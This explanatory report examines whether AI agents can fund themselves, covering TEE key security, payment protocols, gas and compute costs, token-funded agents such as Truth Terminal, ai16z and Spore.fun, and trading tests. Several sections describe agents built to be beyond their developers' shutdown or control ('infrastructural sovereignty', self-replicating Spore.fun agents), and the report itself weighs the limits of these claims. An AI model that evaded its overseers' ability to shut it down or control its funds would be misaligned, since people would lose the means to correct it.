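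The obvious danger for a sealed wallet is that the host reads the private key and takes the money, but forged attestations are a less obvious one. TEE.fail sometimes obtained the secret keys that sign attestations, even from fully updated machines with trusted status (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). Someone with such a signing key could copy an agent's private key, run the agent on an ordinary computer, and present a forged attestation that it was sealed in a TEE. Once forgeries are possible, attestations from honest agents that nobody has attacked are weaker evidence too.

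Attackers may not always need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. The finding concerns one generation of processors, but it undermines the idea that a locked server room is a complete defence.

Intel and AMD did not dispute the results of the physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research does not change the company's position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no fix for the same reason. AMD has made at least one exception. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* offers updates against a different attack that needs physical access, while repeating that the attack is outside the scope of the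 design.

The manufacturers' position makes sense for a hospital that rents a server in a guarded data centre and wants protection from the cloud company's software. It suits a self-funding agent less well, because the agent may rent from a stranger who can open the case and stands to gain whatever is in the wallet.

Sakurai considers waiting for new hardware to solve the problem unrealistic as of 2026, and proposes checking where a machine is instead. Ordinary attestation proves what code a machine is running but not whose building the machine is in. In TEE Anchor, an organisation signs a certificate for the unique identifier of each processor it looks after, and the customer compares that identifier with the one in the attestation. The check added about five milliseconds in Sakurai's tests. Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors, and the Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared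 register of processors and their locations.

These schemes replace trust in the hardware with trust in the company that hosts it. An agent's private key is safest in a guarded building run by a known company, but courts and police can also find that company. An anonymous host is harder for them to reach, but the agent has less protection against theft by the host. With current TEEs, an agent's developer can't fully avoid both risks.

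### Sovereignty from infrastructure

*Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, February 2026) offers the most developed account of how technology could put an agent beyond its maker's control. Hu and Rong argue that an agent can have "infrastructural sovereignty", meaning that in practice no single party can override its continued existence, whereas a state's sovereignty depends on institutions and on recognition by other states. The same program would have no infrastructural sovereignty on an ordinary cloud account, but would have some in a TEE on a network of independent hosts.

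They call the degree of resistance "infrastructural hardness" and examine it in six layers: physical cables, internet protocols, the blockchain, the marketplace for computing, the TEE, and the agent itself. Their example of nearly full sovereignty is Spore.fun, the breeding experiment, which used Phala's network. They write that even its developers could not shut down the agents or access their keys. Truth Terminal ranks lower because X could have suspended its account.

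The blockchain layer can keep running despite legal action against its makers. In *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, Hu and Rong cite Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts that make payments harder to trace. The contracts kept running even though a Dutch court imprisoned a co-founder. However, they needed no language model and no server of their own.

The argument is weaker for the TEE. Hu and Rong reason that a host cannot inspect what it is running and that the manufacturer cannot reach inside, so neither could carry out an order aimed at a particular agent. The physical attacks show that a determined host can look inside, and a host that can't look inside can still turn off the server. The manufacturer has indirect power because it vouches for the attestation keys. If it withdrew its endorsement of a processor, a key service that followed the manufacturer's advice would not give the agent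 its private key at the next restart.

The scheme has no separate layer for key-management services, although they can determine whether an agent can be restored after its machine fails. The claim about Spore.fun's developers therefore depends partly on who could approve new code and new machines for its agents. If the developers could, they had a way to get the keys even though they could not read the memory.

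Hu and Rong allow for partial sovereignty and accept that an agent remains vulnerable to a failure in any layer. But their measure combines resistance to takeover with resistance to shutdown, and an agent can have much more of one than the other. In tee_hee_he's first week, its makers could not get into its X account without breaking the hardware, but they could stop the agent by pulling out a plug.

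## How does an agent pay for gas, computing and model calls?

An agent with a funded wallet can pay for services over the web through x402, a payment standard that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase started. The name comes from code 402, "Payment Required", a standard web server reply that websites hardly used for decades.

### One payment through x402

Suppose the report seller from the first section needs some market data that costs a tenth of a cent. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain*, describe how such a purchase works:

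1. The agent requests the data. The seller's server replies with code 402 and its terms, which include the price, the token it accepts, the blockchain and the address to pay.
2. The agent signs a message that authorises a transfer of 0.001 USDC (Circle's dollar stablecoin) to that address. It repeats the request with the message attached. The message expires after a short time, under two minutes in one example, and contains a one-time number so that nobody can use it twice.
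3. The server forwards the message to a facilitator, a service that checks the signature, the amount and the recipient.
4. If the message passes, the server prepares the data.
5. The server asks the facilitator to settle the payment. The facilitator puts the authorisation into a blockchain transaction, pays the gas and reports the result.
6. The server sends the data.

The agent signs permission for one exact transfer and never sends a transaction itself. The facilitator can't raise the amount or redirect the money, because either change would invalidate the signature. According to Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that supports x402, the facilitator also never holds the funds. Coinbase says settlement takes about a second.

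Wang and colleagues tested 15 facilitators that together handled 99% of x402 transactions, and found that each broke at least one of eight security rules. Some flaws let buyers get a service for free, and others could let a buyer pay and receive nothing. The operators acknowledged the problems and adopted fixes. An agent has little recourse if such a flaw costs it money, because nobody can reverse a settled blockchain payment.

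### Who runs the settlement service?

According to Circle, which runs two facilitators, the seller chooses which facilitator to use, or can check and settle payments itself. Coinbase's CDP Facilitator handles the first 1,000 transactions each month for free, then charges $0.001 per transaction. PayAI, a competitor, charges the same price after 10,000 free settlements and says the fee is meant to cover gas and the cost of connecting to the blockchain.

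Coinbase also screens every payment and declines those that involve sanctioned or high-risk addresses. An agent with sole control of its key may therefore still be unable to buy from a seller that uses Coinbase, and would have to find one with a different facilitator. However, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* that one facilitator handled 64% of x402 payments on Base, a low-cost network that Coinbase built on top of Ethereum.

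Coinbase also sells wallets for agents. It says buyers who use its Agentic Account need a USDC balance but never handle a private key or a gas token. This is convenient for developers, but the agent then relies on Coinbase's systems to sign for it, which carries the custody risks described in the last section. Base has a guide to setting up an agent as a seller. The developer installs ready-made skills and asks the agent in ordinary language to offer its market data at one cent per request, and the agent sets up the paid service.

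### Lightning and cards

L402 begins with the same 402 reply but takes bitcoin over Lightning, a network for small, fast payments that are not recorded individually on the main blockchain. Lightning Labs' *The Agents Are Here and They Want to Transact* (2026) describes lnget, a tool that pays the seller's invoice from the agent's wallet and receives a credential in return. The agent stores the credential and can use it for later requests to the same site without paying again.

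L402 therefore suits an agent that will make many requests to one seller. Basic x402 needs a separate blockchain transaction for every purchase, but Coinbase has since added a batch option in which the buyer signs a voucher for each request and the seller claims thousands of vouchers in one transaction. L402 requires the agent to hold bitcoin, whose value is less steady than a stablecoin's.

Cards work well for an agent whose owner is willing to be responsible for it. When someone pays by card, the bank checks the account and places a hold on the money, and the merchant collects it later. Wang and colleagues compare these two stages to verification and settlement in x402. But with x402 no bank guarantees the payment between the two stages, and the buyer cannot dispute it afterwards.

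Card fees are too high for very small purchases. *The Agent Economy* gives a typical minimum fee of $0.30 plus a percentage, so the fee on a one-cent data request would be at least 30 times the price of the data. The fee matters much less for a month's server rent. The more serious obstacle for a self-funding agent is that a person or company has to open the card account, and can close it.

Some newer systems accept more than one kind of money. The Machine Payments Protocol, which the payments company Stripe developed with the blockchain project Tempo, also uses the 402 reply but does not tie the seller to one payment network. On Tempo's blockchain, an agent can lock up a deposit and sign vouchers against it while using a service. In early 2026, *SoK* rated the protocol the most mature in operation of the protocols it compared.

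### Keeping a gas balance

x402 spares an agent the gas on its purchases, but not on anything else it does. To exchange tokens or call a smart contract, it normally has to send its own transaction and pay for gas in the network's native token, which is ether on both Ethereum and Base. An agent that earns USDC therefore needs some ether as well, and has to buy more before it runs out.

If its ether balance reaches zero, the agent can still receive money, because the sender pays the gas. But it cannot send an ordinary transaction, even to exchange some of its USDC for ether, so an agent with $10,000 in USDC could be stuck for lack of a cent's worth of ether. Anyone could fix this by sending it a little ether. The agent can also still sign x402 payments, so it could keep buying data and model calls, or pay someone in USDC to send it ether. It is simpler to program the agent to buy more ether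 whenever its balance falls below the cost of, say, a hundred transactions.

Some wallets use a paymaster, a service that pays the gas for other people's transactions, sometimes in exchange for stablecoin. Coinbase's facilitator also pays the gas for the one-time approval that certain tokens require before their holder can spend them through x402. A sponsor can stop paying, and it can lose money on failed transactions because they still cost gas. Wang and colleagues found that x402 settlements had cost over $202,000 in gas and fees, including $5,800 for failed transactions.

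Gas is much cheaper on a second-layer network such as Base, which processes transactions separately and records the results on Ethereum in batches, so that many users share the cost. From a sample of receipts, Ling and colleagues estimated that an x402 payment on Base uses 86,288 units of gas at 0.0098 gwei each:

86,288 × 0.0098 gwei ≈ 846 gwei, or about 0.00000085 ether.

That is roughly a quarter of a cent at the ether prices they used. A larger sample, spread over more months, gave about a tenth of a cent. The same action costs far more on Ethereum itself. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) put the median cost of faking or ruining an agent's online reputation at 5.5 cents on Ethereum, about 20 times the 0.27 cents on Base.

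### Servers, models and tools

The agent's most basic purchase is a machine to run on. Large cloud companies generally want a card or bank account. *The Agent Economy* points out that banks ask for government identification, which no agent has. LNVPS rents virtual servers for bitcoin over Lightning without identity checks, according to *Self-Custody for You and Your AI*, the notes to a podcast episode with Roland Bewick of the bitcoin wallet company Alby.

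For model calls, the same notes list PayPerQ, which sells AI use for bitcoin and doesn't require an account. An agent that uses an open-weight model through such a seller can switch to another company that offers the same model. But if the seller is reselling a laboratory's closed model, the laboratory can cut off the seller, and the agent would lose access even if the laboratory had never heard of the agent. A cautious developer would test the agent on an open-weight model in advance, since instructions that work well with one model can fail with another.

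The agent may also need storage, data and software tools. CoinGecko's *Pay-Per-Use Crypto Data (x402)* offers crypto prices without an account, but the company calls the service experimental and recommends an ordinary subscription for serious use. Other sellers can be hard to find, despite the many listings. In June 2026 Coinbase's catalogue of x402 services listed 25,163 resources that took payment on Base, but Ling and colleagues traced them to only 811 payment addresses. Two publishers had produced 77% of the listings from templates. When the researchers contacted the 910 websites behind the catalogue, 474 returned a working payment request.

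An agent also has to decide whether to trust a seller it has never dealt with. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed three public registries on Ethereum to help, one for agents' identities, one for customers' ratings and one for independent checks of agents' work. The standard does not cover payments. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) explains that x402 helps an agent pay, while ERC-8004 helps the other party decide whether to trust it. Each identity is a token, and under Ethereum's later text, whoever owns the token owns the agent and can transfer it, so registering an agent does not make it independent. By 13 May 2026 there were more than 170,000 registrations on three blockchains, but Xiong and colleagues found that only 3% to 15%, depending on the blockchain, had a valid file that listed a service. They also flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers as probably fake and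 coordinated. The registry for independent checks was not yet running. For now, an agent would learn more about a seller from a small test purchase than from the seller's ratings.

### Alby's "child" agent

In February 2026 Alby demonstrated an agent that set up a second, "child" agent and bought what the child needed to run. The first agent, which used the free agent framework OpenClaw, rented a server from LNVPS and bought AI credits from PayPerQ, paying for both over Lightning. Alby describes it as the first AI agent to create a child and pay for its own infrastructure. This claim relies on Alby's own account, and Alby makes the wallet software involved.

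Bewick had already built the parent agent and connected it to a wallet. In Alby's system, a person runs the wallet software, links the agent to it and sets a budget that the agent cannot exceed. Alby says the agent can spend within that budget without a person approving each payment. The parent could buy a server and model use without showing identification or asking for approval, but its owner could have cut off its money at any time. The child would need new funds, from its owner or from customers, once the first server payment and the credits ran out.

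### A day's bill

The bill below shows how the report seller could spend thirty dollars a day to produce forty reports, as assumed in the first section. The facilitator's fee is Coinbase's list price, the data price is the one-cent example in Base's guide, and the gas price comes from Ling and colleagues. Prices for servers and models vary widely, so those two are assumptions: $12 a month for a small server, and $2 per million tokens read and $6 per million written for the model. A token here is a piece of text, typically a short word or part of one, not a blockchain token.

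Each report takes 20 model calls, and each call reads 15,000 tokens and writes 1,000.

| Item | Daily use | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Model, reading | 12 million tokens | $24.00 |
| Model, writing | 0.8 million tokens | $4.80 |
| Server | one small virtual machine | $0.40 |
| Data | 40 requests | $0.40 |
| Gas | 10 transactions of its own on Base | $0.03 |
| Facilitator's fee | 40 sales, after the free allowance | $0.01 |
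| **Total** | | **$29.64** |

Gas accounts for 0.1% of the total, and the model accounts for 97%. Even at 5.5 cents per transaction, as on Ethereum, gas would come to only 55 cents. A cheaper model would save the developer far more. If the model cost a tenth of the assumed price, the total bill would fall to $3.72, although the reports might get worse.

Most of the bill also depends on sales. Without customers, this agent would owe only 43 cents a day for its server and gas. But if it consulted the model every minute to decide what to do next, with 5,000 tokens of input each time, it would use another 7.2 million tokens a day. That would add $14.40 to the daily bill whether or not anyone bought a report. Each report brings in about 27 cents more than it costs to produce, so the agent would have to sell 55 a day to break even, and it would lose money at its current forty.

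### How much of the trade is real?

Coinbase reports that its x402 facilitator has processed over 100 million transactions worth $28 million on Base and Solana, another blockchain. Ling and colleagues independently counted 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, in the 280 days to 23 June 2026. Using a looser method, they counted another 49.5 million on Solana, worth $9.0 million, over the same period.

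They then examined how many of the payments on Base went to someone independent of the payer. They traced each wallet's money to its first source, grouped wallets that shared a funder, and checked whether the payments left the group.

| Payments on Base | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: a wallet pays itself, or the money never leaves a closed group | 21.2% | 54.1% |
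| Internal: payer and recipient belong to the same linked group | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| Unattributed: the recipient is outside any group they could identify | 15.0% | 29.1% |

In November 2025, three wallets made 27 million payments to themselves and then stopped within two seconds of each other. In another case, a funder gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each, and they made 31.6 million payments to a single address. That address received $415,765 and returned 98% of it to the funder, so the exercise cost less than $7,000. Facilitators paid the gas. The operators had a reason to make these payments, because public rankings order services by transaction count and some projects use the same figure to promote their tokens. When the largest facilitator introduced a fee on 1 January 2026, payments began their longest steep fall. Some of the big groups were also shutting down that month, so the fee may not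 be the only cause.

Some internal payments may be genuine, because a company that manages wallets for many customers' agents could produce the same pattern while providing a real service. Ling and colleagues therefore estimate genuine trade on Base as a range. The lower bound of $187,861 counts only payments to services in Coinbase's catalogue from payers with no visible link to the seller. The upper bound of $20.3 million includes everything they could not prove fictitious. The lower bound is about $670 a day for the entire network, and the hypothetical report seller's $40 a day would be 6% of that. Few real sellers earn close to $40 a day. Among the catalogue's payment addresses that had ever received a payment, the median had earned $3.96 in total.

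Even a genuine payment may have a person behind it. Customers of the advertised services mostly paid at particular times of day, whereas payments within the linked groups continued steadily around the clock. The daily pattern suggests that people's needs drove many of the genuine purchases, either directly or through agents working for them. The blockchain record doesn't show whether an agent is supporting itself or spending its owner's money on the owner's errands.

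Allen and colleagues doubt that the case for agents paying in cryptocurrency has been made. They see promise in low fees and in a system that does not assume a human account holder, but note that cryptocurrency is little used for payments generally. They want its supporters to measure its benefits for agents against centralised alternatives, not just show that such payments work. For an agent with a willing owner, a prepaid account with a cloud company might do the same job for less. An agent with no owner can't open that account, so it might have reason to use blockchain payments even if they cost more.

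## What happened to agents funded by their own tokens and trades?

The agents that became famous for holding large sums got their money from gifts, trading, or the rising price of a token linked to them, not from selling services.

### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal, which some people called the first AI millionaire, started with a gift of $50,000. Andy Ayrey, a New Zealand artist and researcher, had made it by further training an open-weight Llama model on conversations with a version of Anthropic's language model Claude and connecting it to an account on X. The bot posted jokes and mock scripture about an obscene internet meme.

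In July 2024 the posts amused Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, who offered the bot a grant. According to the Daily Dot, it asked for a better processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for further training, $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security", and a stipend for Ayrey. Andreessen sent about 0.866 bitcoin. MDZ's *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet* reports that the bot first gave him a made-up bitcoin address, and that nobody could have recovered money sent there. Ayrey created a real wallet and corrected the post in time. The bot's first purchase was access to an image generator, for which it paid Ayrey $1,000.

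Most of Truth Terminal's fortune came from GOAT, a token that it promoted but that an anonymous developer created, according to *Truth Terminal* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024). The token took off in October 2024, and people gave some of their GOAT to the bot. IQ.wiki puts the bot's holdings at 1.93 million tokens, worth more than $832,000 when the total supply was worth over $400 million. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) puts the token's peak value at $1 billion in December 2024 but wrongly identifies Truth Terminal as its issuer. By Blockworks' count, Ayrey and the bot together held only about 0.3% of the supply, all of it gifts, and traders held the rest.

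Ayrey controlled both the money and the posts. IQ.wiki quotes him as saying that he managed the bot's wallet and would transfer it to a legal entity. Blockworks reports that the AI wrote the posts and Ayrey approved them. In the Collective Intelligence Project's interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he explains that he chooses which of the model's possible continuations to follow. Horowitz and Andreessen's description of the bot as autonomous fits how it wrote the posts better than how they were published.

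In January 2025 Ayrey announced a foundation to manage the bot's wallets and intellectual property, so people still decided what happened to its money, though now through an organisation. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025) reports that he saw the foundation as a short-term arrangement and still hoped to make the bot an autonomous entity. According to Jakobson's *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future*, the bot's holdings of Fartcoin, another joke token, went to a private buyer on the condition that the tokens be "held responsibly".

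### Why a token's price is not like a fee for a service

Someone who buys a joke token mostly gets the chance to sell it later at a higher price. That requires new buyers, who come only while people are interested in the token. A one-dollar market report, by contrast, is useful to its buyer whether or not anyone else buys one.

The market value of a token also overstates what its holder could spend. It is the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens, but few of those tokens could ever sell at that price. Many tokens trade through a liquidity pool, a smart contract that holds a reserve of the token and a reserve of some other currency and exchanges one for the other. In the most common design, the product of the two reserves stays constant. If the pool holds *C* dollars and *T* tokens, someone who sells *s* tokens receives, before fees,

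C × s ÷ (T + s).

Suppose the report seller launches a billion tokens and keeps 20 million. The pool holds $100,000 and 10 million tokens, so each token is priced at one cent. On paper, the whole supply is worth $10 million and the agent's share is worth $200,000. If the agent sells its entire share, it receives $100,000 × 20 ÷ 30, or about $66,700, and the price of everyone's tokens falls by 89%.

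Still, $66,700 would pay the report seller's $30-a-day bill for six years. A token sale can therefore support an agent for a long time, as an investment supports a young company with no customers, but it does not meet the break-even condition because the agent cannot count on selling its share again next year. An agent that relies on such sales also has a reason to spend its effort on publicity.

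### ai16z and ElizaOS

The investment fund ai16z, whose name plays on a16z, appeared in October 2024. elizaOS's *Autonomous Investing by AI Agents*, the project's own description, calls it the first DAO led by AI agents. It says the fund was investing in memes "for now" and managed more than $25 million.

Anyone with enough of the ai16z token could pitch trades to the agents, which gave each person a trust score based on their advice. Token holders also governed the DAO, and only their vote could create more tokens. The fund therefore sat somewhere in Buterin's table between an ordinary DAO and an organisation with software at its centre.

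*Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) reports that the ai16z tokens were together worth $2.7 billion at their peak on 9 January 2025, while the treasury never held more than $23 million. At the peak, buyers were paying more than $100 for each dollar of assets in the fund. One of the treasury's three largest holdings was the ai16z token itself, so a fall in the token's price would also have reduced the treasury's value.

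Nobody outside the project can tell what share of the trades was automatic. The fund's software, a free framework for building agents, can trade only if a developer adds an optional plug-in, and developers don't have to publish which plug-ins an agent uses. The blockchain records each trade but not whether the program or a person started it. The team told Yu and colleagues that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight, and described its long-term goal as a marketplace where people supply private knowledge and agents turn it into advice.

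In January 2025 the project took the name ElizaOS to avoid confusion with the venture capital firm. The software spread well beyond the fund to projects such as Spore.fun.

### Spore.fun

Spore.fun was an attempt to breed agents that had to raise their own money or die. Marvin Tong and his colleagues at Phala, the TEE company, launched it on 25 December 2024 under the rule that only an AI may create an AI. Each agent ran ElizaOS inside a TEE and went through the same life cycle:

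1. The agent launches a token on Pump.fun, a website for creating tokens on the Solana blockchain, and generates the login details for its own X account.
2. It posts on X to attract buyers. Its treasury is supposed to pay the rent for the TEE.
3. If the token's fully diluted valuation (its price multiplied by every token that could ever exist) reaches $500,000, the agent may reproduce. It copies its "genome", a file of settings such as how often it posts, makes random changes, and starts offspring with their own wallets and tokens.
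4. If it misses the threshold within a set time, for example 14 days, it destroys itself and its remaining money goes to a common treasury.

The rules either changed over time or differ between accounts. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (Chaffer, Cotlage and Goldston, 2025) describes agents that shut down when their valuation falls below a floor, after which their money goes to their parent.

Hu and Rong followed the experiment from January to April 2025. They collected 17,214 posts by the original agent, 16,268 of them replies to other accounts, and traced token launches, prices and payments on Solana. They interviewed two of the core developers for an hour each. The study is the fullest account of such an experiment, but it covers only one run, and much of its explanation comes from people who built the system.

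The original agent had 13 descendants: two in the second generation, six in the third, four in the fourth and one in the fifth. The copying and funding steps worked as designed, but all 13 had died by the time Hu and Rong wrote. The original survived, and on 18 May 2025 its token was worth $1.1 million and its wallet held about $114,000. The study gives no figures for the agents' computing bills, so it can't show whether the original took in more than it cost to run.

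Traders decided which agents survived, and they had little reason to judge an agent's abilities. The second-generation agents, Adam and Eve, attracted large sums almost as soon as their tokens appeared, before either had done anything notable. Hu and Rong conclude that public attention can matter more to an agent's early prospects than its code.

Some traders, known as snipers, watched the public wallets that paid for new launches. These snipers were either bots or people. When a parent agent launched a token for its child, they bought the initial supply in the same block of transactions. This left ordinary buyers with nothing at the starting price and the new agent with little money to trade against. The study reports that snipers wiped out "Generation 1" this way, which presumably means early launches, since the original agent outlived everything else.

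The first defence was to spread the money over seven possible launches and keep the one the snipers had touched least. Ordinary buyers complained that this looked like a planned fraud. In the next version, the agent launched candidates at random, abandoned any with suspicious early trading, and published a token's address only when the buying looked natural. Hu and Rong compare this to an arms race between species, although the improvement came from patches the developers wrote, not from mutation and selection among the agents.

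The descendants came to behave differently. Adam and Eve had identical code, but when a developer proposed adding "community DNA" to their offspring, Adam posted that his line should have no features for human interaction, while Eve welcomed the proposal. Tong turned this disagreement into two sets of rules. Adam's descendants would launch without protection from snipers and accept many deaths in the hope of a few big successes. Eve's would take proposals from people, limit how much each person could contribute, and reserve fixed shares of their money for operating costs and for their parent.

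Hu and Rong attribute the difference to each agent's stored memories combined with the randomness of the language model, and they reject the idea that it reflects intent. Two agents are too few to rule out chance alone. Outsiders could also influence agents through memory, as trolls found when they repeated an insult often enough for an agent to store it and start using it.

Token holders influenced the agents by trading their tokens, replying to them on X, and voting on the traits of their offspring. X could suspend an agent's account, and it required a verified phone number from anyone using its developer tools. The developers had the most direct control. According to the study, they could end any agent at will with a kill switch. This contradicts *Sovereign Agents*, the later paper in which Hu and Rong wrote that even the developers could not shut the agents down. The 2025 study deserves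 more weight on this point because it drew on interviews with those developers.

### Botto

Botto, launched in 2021, has a token but also sells art. The German artist Mario Klingemann designed the software, which generates large numbers of images. Each week token holders vote on a selection, and the winning image is auctioned as an NFT. The votes also influence what the software makes next. By the end of 2024 the sales had brought in more than $5 million, which the project divides between voters and a treasury that pays its costs.

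Botto auctions its pictures to people who want them, so it can earn money even in a week when nobody buys its token. That makes it closer to a business than Truth Terminal was, but people make its most important commercial decision, which picture to sell. Art prices also depend on fashion and hopes of resale, and Klingemann's reputation probably helped.

### How many of these agents really traded?

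Yu and colleagues started with about 1,900 cryptocurrency projects that CoinGecko had tagged as AI, plus 182 from a venture funding database. They kept those that worked with blockchain-based financial services, were mainly for investment, and advertised their use of AI. From the remaining 1,035, they picked ten large projects that represented different strategies and degrees of openness.

Only three of the ten, ai16z, Axelrod and Alpha Arena, actively traded pooled money. Two moved customers' funds between savings-like services, and five gave advice or simulated trades. The researchers chose the ten deliberately, so we cannot use this result to estimate what fraction of all 1,035 trade. But their interviews also suggest that active trading is uncommon. The team behind Virtuals Protocol, a platform where people had launched more than 17,000 agents, said that most were basic connections to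 other services and few could carry out advanced trades.

Four of the ten projects had public wallet addresses, but Yu and colleagues could not verify that software was making the decisions at any of them. As with ai16z, the blockchain does not record whether a person or software started a trade. Yu and colleagues suggest publishing signed logs that link each decision to a trade, or running the agent in a trusted execution environment (TEE).

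Yu and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that when a fund's wallet address is public, other traders can anticipate its trades and profit at its expense, much as the snipers did to Spore.fun. A fund can avoid this by hiding its trades, but its investors then have to trust it.

### Who made money?

Yu and colleagues measured returns for the 925,323 wallets that had held tokens from 11 projects on Solana, including ai16z and Truth Terminal. They counted each increase in a wallet's end-of-day balance as a purchase at that day's price and each decrease as a sale, assuming the oldest tokens were sold first. Each wallet's result was the profit or loss on its sales plus the change in value of the tokens it still held.

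At their peak, the holders had paper gains of either $2.4 billion or $3.85 billion, as the study gives both figures. By the last snapshot, at the end of February 2026, they had together lost $191.7 million. The combined results below for ai16z, Aiccelerate DAO and the last row are calculated from the study's averages.

| Token | Wallets | Share in profit | Median result | Combined result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
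| ai16z | 323,320 | 26.1% | −$3.93 | −$4.5 million |
| GOAT (Truth Terminal) | 287,946 | 35.8% | −$0.01 | +$24.1 million |
| Zerebro | 222,433 | 23.7% | −$0.19 | +$8.4 million |
| Aiccelerate DAO | 9,982 | 6.2% | −$29.69 | −$165.8 million |
| Seven others | 81,642 | 4.3% to 27.5% | −$21.05 to $0 | −$53.9 million |

Aiccelerate DAO, with about 1% of the wallets, accounts for 87% of the net loss. The typical holder of the three largest tokens lost less than four dollars. The movement of money within these markets is therefore more informative than the headline loss. Winners gained about $2.2 billion and losers lost about $2.4 billion, with 81.4% of the gains going to 2,590 wallets, the top 1% of those that made a profit. Yu and colleagues compare the pattern to a Ponzi scheme, in which later participants' money pays earlier ones, but they do not accuse the projects of planning it.

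The agents' treasuries did better, with a combined gain of $34.3 million. This did not reliably help token holders, because they had no claim on the treasuries. Aiccelerate DAO's treasury made money while its token holders lost heavily, and the reverse happened at Truth Terminal.

The treasury figures are also uncertain because the method cannot distinguish transfers from trades. If a project moves tokens that have risen in price to another of its own wallets, the calculation records a profitable sale. It records gifts as purchases at the market price, which matters for a project like Truth Terminal that relied on gifts.

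Yu and Sui work at Pantera Capital, a cryptocurrency investment firm, and Zhao works at Ava Labs, a blockchain company. They interpret the losses as signs of an immature market, not of an inherently flawed business model. Their evidence equally fits a harsher reading, that most of these tokens never had a source of value apart from later buyers. For example, Axelrod's treasury never held more than $2,244, although its token was worth $22.7 million at its peak.

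### Alpha Arena

In October 2025, a company named Nof1 tested AI trading with real money and without a token in an experiment called Alpha Arena. Nof1 gave each of six language models $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency derivatives on Hyperliquid, a blockchain-based exchange. The models received the same market data and instructions, and the software placed their trades without a person approving each one.

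When the first season ended in early November, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max had gained about 22% and DeepSeek V3.1 about 5%. The other four lost money: Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 31%, Grok 4 about 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro about 57% and GPT-5 about 63%. Roughly $43,000 of the original $60,000 remained.

The contest is good evidence that a model can run a trading account without approval, but weak evidence of which model trades best. It lasted less than three weeks, each model had only one account, and borrowing magnified every gain and loss. With six models making risky bets, one might well finish 22% ahead by luck.

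Longer tests give some support to the pessimistic reading. Yu and colleagues cite a four-month test on American shares in which most language-model agents failed to beat buying and holding the shares. In another study, the design of the software around the model affected profits more than the choice of model did. All these tests used models that developers have since replaced with much stronger ones, so they can't show how today's models would perform. Better models also don't guarantee better returns, because an agent's competitors can use them too.

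Nof1 supplied the money, wrote the instructions and could stop the contest at any time. The agents also didn't have to pay for their own computing. If that computing cost $30 a day, an agent with a $10,000 account would need to earn about 110% a year just to cover it.

### What was left by 2026

Agent tokens fell by an average of 93% from their highest prices. SOL, Solana's own currency, fell 54% from peak to trough during the study period, so the general fall in cryptocurrency prices explains only part of the agent tokens' losses.

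The ai16z treasury held $138,957 on 30 November 2025, down 99.4% from its peak. ElizaOS survived as software for building agents, which had always depended less on the fund's trades than the token did. The last agent recorded as born on Spore.fun was the only one in the fifth generation.

Truth Terminal's wealth is harder to establish. Yu and colleagues list $17,485 under its management in November 2025, while MDZ reports gains of $66 million. The first figure is a balance on a particular day and the second is a total of gains, and the foundation may also hold assets in wallets that the researchers did not count. MDZ also reports that the bot cannot spend any of the money.

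## Can an agent earn its keep by working?

To support itself by working, an agent has to meet the break-even condition from the first section. Qu and colleagues write it out as

expected revenue ≥ model calls + tools + cloud computing + transaction fees + failed attempts,

with both sides measured over the same period, such as a week. The report seller's daily bill left out failed attempts. They matter most when a client can refuse the work, because the agent has by then paid for the computing and receives nothing.

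Suppose the report seller takes up freelance design. Each project pays $200 if the client accepts the result and nothing otherwise, and each attempt costs $50. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, its average profit per attempt is

$200 × p − $50.

The agent breaks even when its success rate, *p*, is 25%. It makes $10 per attempt at 30% and loses $10 at 20%. Even at 30%, it spends an average of $167 on computing for every $200 it earns, mostly on work that clients reject.

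The condition is about averages, so an agent can meet it and still go bankrupt. An agent that starts with $200 can afford four attempts. At a 30% success rate, there is a 24% chance that all four fail and the agent runs out of money before its first payment. With $600 it can afford twelve attempts, and the chance that they all fail is 1.4%. Qu and colleagues therefore expect an agent to keep a reserve against bad luck.

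They also point out that no thorough benchmark measures an agent's revenue and costs together. Many success stories give only the revenue. In one that they cite, an agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is roughly ten cents a post, so the agent made a profit only if each post cost less than that to write and publish.

### Automaton

In February 2026, the developer Sigil Wen released free software for agents that have to pay for their own computing or stop. According to Conway Research's *Automaton*, the project's code and documentation, an agent's setup program creates an Ethereum wallet and uses it to register for Conway's services. It also asks the person installing it for a name, a creator's address and a "genesis prompt", the agent's opening instruction.

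The agent then works in a loop. In each round, the software gives the model its balance, identity and history, and the model chooses an action. The agent can run commands on a virtual machine, register website addresses, call other models and make blockchain transactions. A separate program checks the balance and runs scheduled tasks while the agent sleeps. The agent also keeps a file describing itself, which it rewrites over time.

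The agent has to spend less as its credit balance falls:

| Tier | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Normal | Uses a leading model and wakes often |
| Low | Switches to a cheaper model, wakes less often and drops inessential tasks |
| Critical | Makes as few model calls as possible and looks for any source of income |
| Dead | Stops, because the balance is zero |

Switching to a cheaper model makes the agent's money last longer, but it may make the agent worse at earning. In the freelance example, a model that costs $10 per attempt and succeeds 10% of the time earns the same average profit as one that costs $50 and succeeds 30% of the time. If the cheaper model succeeded only 4% of the time, the agent would lose an average of $2 per attempt and eventually run out of money.

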